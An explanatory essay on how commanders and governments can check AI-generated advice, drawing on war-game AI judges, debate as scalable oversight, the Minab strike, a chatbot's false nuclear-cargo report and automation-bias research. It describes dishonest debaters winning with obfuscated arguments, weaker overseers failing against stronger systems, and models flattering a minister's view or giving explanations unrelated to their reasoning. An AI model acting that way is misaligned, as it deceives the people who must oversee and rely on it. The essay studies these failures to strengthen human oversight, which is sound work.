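Experts can't grade thousands of options, so developers increasingly ask another AI to do it. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), an October preprint, compares these AI judges with the umpires of war games, who have faced the same difficulty for two centuries. In the 1820s, Prussian umpires used tables and dice to decide the effect of cannon fire. By the 1870s, many had given up the tables, which were too slow, and used their own judgement. Modern handbooks call the first method rigid and the second free. Under a semi-rigid method, the umpire starts with the result given by the rules and may change it.

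Epstein tested these methods on 378 actions from nine games about an AI security incident. The players followed a script. For each action, a player claimed a chance of success, the umpire turned the claim and the supporting arguments into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept every die roll fixed and changed only the umpire. In one case, a player claimed 60% and the die showed 10. The rules required a 9 and added 2 to the roll for the player's arguments, so the action succeeded. An AI judge using its own judgment required a 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

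He then had each judge rule on the same actions again.

| Judge | Outcomes that changed on a second run, semi-rigid | Outcomes that changed on a second run, free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one judge with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more than a second run did, and nine games are too few to be sure even of that. The amount of freedom the judge had mattered more than which company made it. This is partly to be expected, since a judge that starts from a fixed number has less room to vary.

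A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the outcomes that the rules had produced, but the number of successes rose by only 8, because 24 outcomes changed from failure to success and 16 changed the other way. An AI judge may therefore be good enough to compare two systems over hundreds of memoranda and still be unreliable about the single memorandum that a government has in a crisis.

Some of the exercise's conclusions also depended on very few rulings. The finding that a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work depended on 15 rulings. This finding appeared in six of nine games under the rules and in all nine under the panel, and the number of games in which it appeared changed every time a judge ran again. Epstein recommends counting the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about the quality of the judge.

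The judges gave no useful warning of their own instability. They could answer that they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 panel rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56. The panel's rulings were no more likely to differ from the rules when the judges were widely split than when they nearly agreed.

Epstein says that none of this measures accuracy, because nobody knows which rulings were right and no human panel judged the same actions. The rigid method gives the same ruling every time, but it starts from the player's own claim, so a player who claims 90% instead of 60% needs to roll a 3 instead of a 9. A staff that graded an adviser this way would reward confident memos. The study also comes from the organisation that designed the exercise, and it hasn't been peer-reviewed.

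### Checking one claim at a time

Someone who couldn't have come up with a plan can often check parts of it. An officer may never have thought of moving the garrison by fishing boat, but she can find out how many boats there are and how many soldiers each can hold.

Software can do some of this checking. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model split long answers into single facts and look each one up with a search engine. The program agreed with human checkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged the program right in 76. The method suits claims such as the range of a landing craft, but it could not check the most important claim in the island memorandum, which is about the neighbour's intentions, because a search would not reveal them.

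High accuracy on single claims also does not guarantee that a whole memorandum is accurate. If a memorandum makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 are true. An error in the name of a frigate may not matter, but it matters a great deal if the claim that garrisons deter this neighbour is false. The checker has to know which claims the recommendation depends on, and counterfactual tests can help identify them.

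True claims also don't guarantee a sound conclusion, and checking a text claim by claim can miss what it leaves out. Every sentence about the landing craft could pass a fact-check even if the memorandum left out the storms.

Some claims are much easier to refute than to confirm. An adviser can show that a garrison is the best move only by considering every reply the neighbour could make, but a critic can show that it's a bad move by finding one good reply. This is a reason to have a second system look for faults in the advice.

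### Two systems before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and attack the weakest points in each other's case, and a person decides which one won. The judge doesn't have to work through the whole problem. If one system says the neighbour can't land troops in autumn and the other says it did so last October, the judge only needs to check whether that landing happened. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

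Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a story, and the judges, who hadn't, answered questions about it. Debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48% without help to 76%, and human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate mainly helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked. It had no consistent advantage when the judge could see the whole question.

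A minister also has to judge advice based on hundreds of reports that her staff has read and she hasn't. But Khan's debaters could prove a point by quoting the story, and software confirmed that the quotation was genuine. Debaters arguing about whether the neighbour's leader would back down soon run out of passages to quote. The judge then has to decide which argument sounds better, and persuasive systems are good at making their arguments sound better whether or not they are right.

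The success of oversight also depends on how much stronger the system is than its overseer. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) rated models on a scale like the one used for chess players and estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger system. With a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91%, the estimated success rate was 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games. Even debate would fail about half the time, which makes it a weak basis for a decision about war.

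A dishonest debater can also win with an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after trying debate with people. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a form of debate that avoids the problem in theory, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probability of each step. On the island, that condition fails when p is close to 0.2, where the staff most needs help, because a small change in one estimate then reverses the advice.

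Two copies of one model may also share a mistake. If both learned that garrisons deter, the judge will not hear the argument that this neighbour is an exception. Using debaters from different developers might help, though they were trained on many of the same books. Epstein's software has an untested version in which the player can answer the umpire's reasoning once before the die is rolled. Running that version would test whether an objection improves a ruling or only gives the more persuasive side another chance.

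### Checks made for human advisers

Governments developed checks on expert advice long before AI. The main US standard for intelligence analysis is Intelligence Community Directive 203, reissued in 2015. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, explain any change from earlier judgements, and state how likely things are. It also defines the terms for likelihood, so that "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%.

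These ranges suit a machine as well as a person. On the original numbers, the government should send the garrison if the probability of a landing is above 20%, so it should act even on a memorandum that calls a landing "unlikely", though the word sounds like advice to wait. If the garrison removed only a quarter of the risk, the threshold would be 40%, and the staff would need the number because "unlikely" could mean a probability above or below that.

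In a key-assumptions check, analysts list the assumptions their judgement depends on and ask what would show each one to be false. The memorandum assumes that the neighbour's leader can afford to back down and that any landing would take the island. A language model can list assumptions quickly, but the list may not match what its advice depends on. The staff can check by reversing an assumption in the brief, running the model again and seeing whether the advice changes.

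In analysis of competing hypotheses, a method popularised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, an analyst lists all the explanations in a table and marks which evidence conflicts with each. Loaded landing craft fit both an invasion and a realistic exercise, so they do little to distinguish the two. Stocks of fresh blood at the port are more informative, because an exercise seldom needs them. A model can fill in the table, and an officer who could not have produced it can still dispute any cell.

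Long use of the analysis of competing hypotheses doesn't prove that it works. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability problem to intelligence analysts, some of whom had been trained in the method and used it. Those who used the method judged the usefulness of information better than an untrained group, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Averaging several analysts' estimates and correcting them for logical consistency helped much more. Software can easily do both, although averaging repeated answers from one model won't remove an error that the model makes every time.

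Red teams argue the opponent's side or attack the plan. A model can do this with no career at risk, and it can keep raising objections after earlier ones are ignored. But it may lack independence. A human red team is useful largely because its members have different experience from the planners and owe them nothing, whereas a second copy of the planning model has the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots.

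Military planners also ask whether a course of action is feasible (the forces can do it with the time and resources they have), suitable (it would achieve the aim) and acceptable (the result justifies the losses, resources and risk). The DASH graders' "viable and tactically valid" seems closest to feasibility. Software can help to check feasibility, because questions about ships, fuel and distances have definite answers. Suitability depends on how the neighbour responds, so judging it involves all the difficulties of forecasting.

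Other checks assume an adviser who can be held to account. Directive 203 requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, and gives analysts someone to complain to if they think an agency is breaching the standards. That protects a person who feels pressure and might resist it. A model that leans towards the minister's view will not report this, so staff must look for the cause in its training and in the wording of the request. The duty to explain a change of judgement also assumes that the analyst remembers the old judgement and will have to defend the new one, which may not be true of a model.

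Acceptability is the hardest test to hand over to an AI system. Software can estimate that a garrison would require 10 units and might lead to a hundred deaths. Deciding whether the island is worth that is a judgement, not a calculation that an expert could do better, and someone has to accept the consequences on behalf of the people who will bear them. A minister who accepts them can lose an election or face an inquiry. If she writes only that the system rated the plan acceptable, nobody has judged whether the island is worth it.

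## What can a commander or government check before acting?

A minister who accepts responsibility for a plan may have had days to question her staff about it. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, AI systems helped produce recommendations much faster than that. The war provides the best evidence so far of how meaningful human approval is when software determines how quickly decisions are made, though most of that evidence is about choosing targets rather than strategy.

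### Maven in the war with Iran

US forces relied mainly on the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform made by the data company Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and its first software classified objects in drone footage. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told the Carnegie Endowment that a colonel on the team then pushed for a shared digital battlefield map with built-in AI, which was controversial among his colleagues.

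According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven now combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. It uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

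*The AI War on Iran* (Democracy Now!, 2026) replays a claim by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, that planning about 1,000 targets for an earlier Gulf war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 40 hours a week, each target got 2.4 minutes on average. Sankar was promoting his own company's product, so the figure needs independent confirmation, but his claim indicates that the supplier considers this speed an achievement.

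Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI helped staff process large amounts of information quickly, but that humans made the final decisions about what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 deaths, while a later UN mission counted 157. More than 100 of the dead were children. The school had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016.

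The reports largely agree that the underlying error was in US records, which still listed the building as a military facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late.

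AI's part in the strike is disputed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blamed the people who compile target lists years in advance. Bloomberg's later account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry lists the outdated intelligence, but also hurried timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision.

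These accounts are compatible. People could have misclassified the building, Maven could have recommended it because of their mistake, and an officer could have approved it. None of the published reporting shows that software chose the school independently. Until the Pentagon releases its inquiry, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much the recommendation influenced the officers.

An officer who saw only the words "naval facility" had no reason to refuse the strike, even with more time to review it. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Albergotti points out that an internet search would have turned up the school. An AI system that compared the target list with public maps might therefore have prevented the strike. Central Command has since tightened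 its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

### Target lists and strategic advice

Choosing targets is a narrower task than advising on strategy. A system that nominates targets has to identify buildings and vehicles and match weapons to them, while a strategic adviser has to say whether hitting them would serve the government's aims once the opponent has responded. An article in War on the Rocks explains that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still be a bad idea if, for example, it kills a commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire.

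*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets after a month, but that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and few tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that the targeting systems don't address whether more strikes lead to strategic success. This doesn't show that the systems failed at targeting. Claude's ranking of targets by strategic importance comes closer to strategy, but it still takes the decision to fight as given.

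There is much less evidence of AI giving strategic advice to leaders. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes a letter in which two Democratic members of Congress cited press reports that President Trump spent hours with the chatbot Grok in December 2025. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro, which calls for the same kind of forecast as the one in the island memorandum. The letter doesn't say what Grok answered or whether the answer affected the decision to capture Maduro.

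Companies also sell forecasts of world events to the US military. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* (2026) reports that retired generals and defence officials helped one such firm, Rhombus, and that the firm's sales pitch didn't always match the records. The pitch is evidence of demand for strategic forecasts, but it doesn't show that commanders acted on them.

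A factual error can also push a government into a strategic decision. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot intercepted signals and details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a formal report, which went out across the military.

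Aircraft were already flying when officials checked the claim's source and stopped the operation. One source said the report had "almost started a war". The account comes from four unnamed people, and the Pentagon didn't comment. If the account is accurate, people gave every order and nobody had asked the chatbot whether to confront China, but the false claim was enough to make boarding the ship seem necessary.

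### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems missing from the output. In the island case, a staff might send the garrison because the memorandum recommends it, or never consider prolonging the talks because the memorandum omits them.

The military has known for decades that relying on automated systems can be dangerous. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that the system ran largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

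In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias. Participants had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Brief training courses might therefore make inexperienced officers more prone to the bias. But the participants were members of the public and had nothing at stake, so the pattern among officers could differ.

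Professional expertise helps people catch bad AI advice, but not enough. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

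Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when they are demonstrably wrong. The radiology results fall roughly in that range, but no single rate applies in general, because the rate depends on how visible the error is, how often the system has been right before, and how much time people have.

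Explanations don't necessarily help people spot an AI's bad advice. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which used review-reading tasks and law-school admission questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding explanations made no significant difference.

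Explanations can reduce reliance on wrong answers when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in 2023 in five experiments with 731 people, mostly on solving mazes. A highlighted path through a hard maze helps because anyone can see where it crosses a wall. In the island memorandum, a link to the dated photograph of the landing craft would help in a similar way. Three fluent paragraphs about deterrence would not, because the reader has nothing to compare them with.

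Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people, for example by asking them to decide first or making them wait for the recommendation. Both methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, so a commander under pressure would have a reason to switch them off.

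### What approval in seconds involves

Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The usual illustration is that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each.

This figure is an average pace, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each would have had about 29 minutes per strike. Planners had also selected many of the targets years earlier. A minister may likewise sign a plan in ten seconds after studying it for a week, so approval time doesn't show how well anyone checked the plan.

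A recommendation has been checked only if someone with the time and information to find a mistake has looked for one. In 86 seconds, an officer seeing a target for the first time can confirm that the coordinates match the list, or that an image shows a ship and not a bus, but he can't find out whether the list is up to date. If he has no information beyond what the system displays, his approval adds almost nothing to its recommendation.

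The number of recommendations an officer rejects is a rough test of his review. If a system is wrong in 5 of 100 recommendations and he rejects only one, he has missed at least four mistakes. A better test is to plant known errors in an exercise. The island staff could give its officers 40 memoranda, ten of which rest on an out-of-date report, and count how many of the ten each officer catches with one minute per memorandum and with thirty. If officers catch one in a minute and seven in thirty, the staff knows that approval after a one-minute review is little protection against such errors.

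### What the law and official policy require

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people. Under Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. If they doubt whether a school is in military use, another article requires them to presume it is not. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to take precautions binding on all states, and US military guidance also requires feasible precautions.

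Many states take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Several also declared that commanders must base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This protects a commander who acted sensibly on a report that later turned out to be false, but not one who could easily have checked the report and chose not to. The legal issue in Minab is therefore partly whether the strike's planners could feasibly have found the 2019 note or the school's own website. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes.

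A fast system makes this standard harder to apply, because it leaves less time to check each target but can also make more information available. A government that chooses to strike 1,000 targets in a day can hardly claim that the resulting shortage of time is beyond its control, unless the military situation required that pace.

These rules barely apply to the island memorandum, because sending troops to an island the government already holds isn't an attack. The UN Charter limits when states may use force, but no treaty requires a government to verify a forecast before acting on it. The deployment could pass legal review without anyone asking whether it would provoke a war.

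US policy has a similar gap. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't cover a chatbot that drafts an intelligence report, because the chatbot isn't a weapon. Officials and analysts told CNN that no single set of guidelines covers the various AI tools that US forces use. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* cites the department's figure of more than 1.3 million users on its GenAI.mil platform within five months.

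Jensen and colleagues list seven states that have promised, in varying terms, to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea and Israel, the other two nuclear-armed states, are not on the list. The pledges aren't binding, but keeping them would rule out a machine that launches nuclear missiles by itself.

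These pledges don't cover advice that shapes the decision. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning of an attack. One AI system has summarised the sensor data and called the warning "highly reliable". Another has reduced a dozen possible responses to three, all of them nuclear. If the president chooses one, the government has kept its pledge because a human made the decision, even though software determined what she believed and which options she saw. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using AI throughout the nuclear decision-making process may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. It calls for a review of nuclear command systems and the conventional platforms and sensors around them. A pledge that covered advice would have to include the steps before the decision, for instance by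 requiring people to draw up the list of options and label every claim that comes from a model.

### Checks before adoption

The government has to run the slowest checks before it relies on a system at all. The table shows three of them applied to the island adviser.

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Variation tests | Advice that follows the minister's preference or the order of the options | A mistake that appears in every version, such as the belief that garrisons always deter |
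| Simulated crises | More aggressive advice when the brief contains a deadline | How the neighbour's real leader would respond |
| Audits of the supplier and the data | Old reports, unconnected databases, unannounced changes of model | Facts that nobody has recorded |

A data audit would have had the best chance of preventing the strike on Minab, because it could have revealed that analysts were writing notes in a tool that never updated the target list. On the island, auditors could choose 50 facts that changed in the past year, such as a ship that moved to another port, and ask the system about each. If the system gives the old answer for 12 of them, officers need to check the date of every report it cites.

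The government also has to decide in advance who may refuse a recommendation and what happens if the system is unavailable. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that officers practise challenging AI advice as part of their education, and that headquarters keep a way of working without the software. They argue that commanders develop judgement by exercising it, so people who only approve recommendations may lose the ability to recognise a bad one.

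### The last half hour

Suppose the island memorandum arrives half an hour before the last transport aircraft can leave. The system puts the chance of a landing at 0.3 and recommends sending the garrison. The other numbers are unchanged. Nobody has time for a simulation or an audit, but a few people can make four checks at once.

One officer checks the source of the most important factual claim, that the exercise is cover for a landing. She opens the report behind it and looks at the date, who wrote it, what they observed directly and whether a chatbot produced any of it. This check stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. On the island, it would catch last year's badly scanned report and show whether three apparently separate reports repeat a single intercepted call. It would miss an error in a record that everyone regards as authoritative, as in Minab, and it would not reveal that the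 neighbour had staged something an observer accurately reported.

The case for the garrison depends on an assumption about how much of the risk it removes. With p at 0.3, the expected loss without a garrison is 30, so a garrison that costs 10 is worthwhile only if it removes more than a third of the risk. The minister can ask the officer who knows the neighbour best whether it would remove more than a third, and why. She doesn't need to know the exact share. This check would expose an assumption for which nobody has any evidence, but it would miss one that the officer and the system share.

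**The fact that would reverse the advice.** The garrison might provoke a landing. If the chance of that is q, the expected loss with the garrison is 50p + 100q(1 − p) + 10. At p = 0.3, this exceeds 30 when q is more than about 7%, so even a small chance of provocation would make the garrison a mistake. Someone should spend the remaining minutes looking for evidence of it, such as a speech in which the leader promised to respond or his reaction to an earlier deployment. The search would find a warning that the staff had on file but didn't give to the system, though not an intention that the leader has told nobody about.

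A commander or government can ask a second adviser, who should get the original reports but not the memorandum, which might influence the answer. Agreement between the two advisers is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. The table is for a choice between two options, with two advisers who are each wrong 20% of the time.

| Relationship between the advisers' mistakes | Chance that both are wrong | Chance that they are wrong if they agree |
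|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 4% | 6% |
| Half come from a shared cause | 11% | 14% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% |

Asking the same model again guards only against a chance error. A second opinion from another developer's model is better, and one from an officer who has served in the neighbour's capital is probably better still. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn that forces that rely on similar AI systems may all overlook the same deception. If the two answers differ, the minister learns that the case is less clear than the memorandum suggests, though not which answer is right.

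If there is time for only one check, the source check is usually best because it takes minutes and can produce a definite answer. Searching for a fact that would reverse the advice matters more when the sources are sound and the main danger is how the opponent will respond. Asking the model to justify its advice at length is a poor use of the time, since the explanation may not reflect how it reached that advice and could simply make the minister more confident.

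### Records and review

Afterwards, reviewers need the exact request, the model version, the reports it received, every answer it gave and any changes officers made. They also need to know what each officer thought before seeing the advice, so they can distinguish officers who agreed with the system from those who deferred to it. The War on the Rocks article notes that a 2021 review of a mistaken US strike in Kabul reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed, and warns that reviewers can't learn from mistakes in this way if nobody can follow how an AI system chose its target.

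*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) recommends that militaries report after each operation on where AI-supported choices worked or failed, and that independent boards investigate failures. The law may also require leaders to keep records of their exchanges with AI. The members of Congress who wrote to Trump argued that his exchanges with Grok fall under the Presidential Records Act, which makes a president's official records public property.

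In the island case, a review could show that the report was a year old, that the officer had six minutes to read it, and that she had approved all of the system's last 60 recommendations. But if no landing came, that wouldn't show that the garrison had deterred one, so the review couldn't establish whether the advice was right. Reviewers should also look at cases in which the government rejected the advice or nothing went wrong. If they investigate only disasters, they won't learn how often the same poor checking did no harm.

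### The cost of delay

The delay caused by checking can do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. A crew under missile attack may have only seconds to act, and a mobile launcher may disappear before a lawyer can review the strike. The first strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, and a slower campaign might have given him time to hide. Supporters of faster systems add that rivals are building them too, and that the side that always waits for a second opinion will lose. The War on the Rocks article accepts that this argument may be right, but proposes using AI to speed up the checking as well, for example with a second system that looks for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation.

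A wrong recommendation can start an unnecessary fight, and some deadlines exist only because planners set them. Planners may have wanted to hit the naval base before its crews could leave, but the school building in Minab had stood in the same place for years, so they could have checked its status at any time before the war.

The island example shows how to compare the two losses. Take p as 0.3 again, and suppose there is a 5% chance that the neighbour's leader would respond to any garrison by landing immediately. If the leader would do this, sending the garrison leads to a loss of 110, compared with an expected 30 without it. A check that always revealed this would save 80 units in 5% of cases, or 4 units on average. If six hours of checking adds an expected loss of 2 units, because the neighbour might land first, the check is worth making as long as it would work in more than half of such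 cases. If the delay adds 5 units, the government should act without checking.

The government can save time by preparing while it checks. It could load the aircraft and brief the troops, then hold them at the airfield until the officers report back, much as US forces were already in the air when the truth about the Chinese ship emerged. But the neighbour may see the aircraft loading and conclude that the garrison is on its way.
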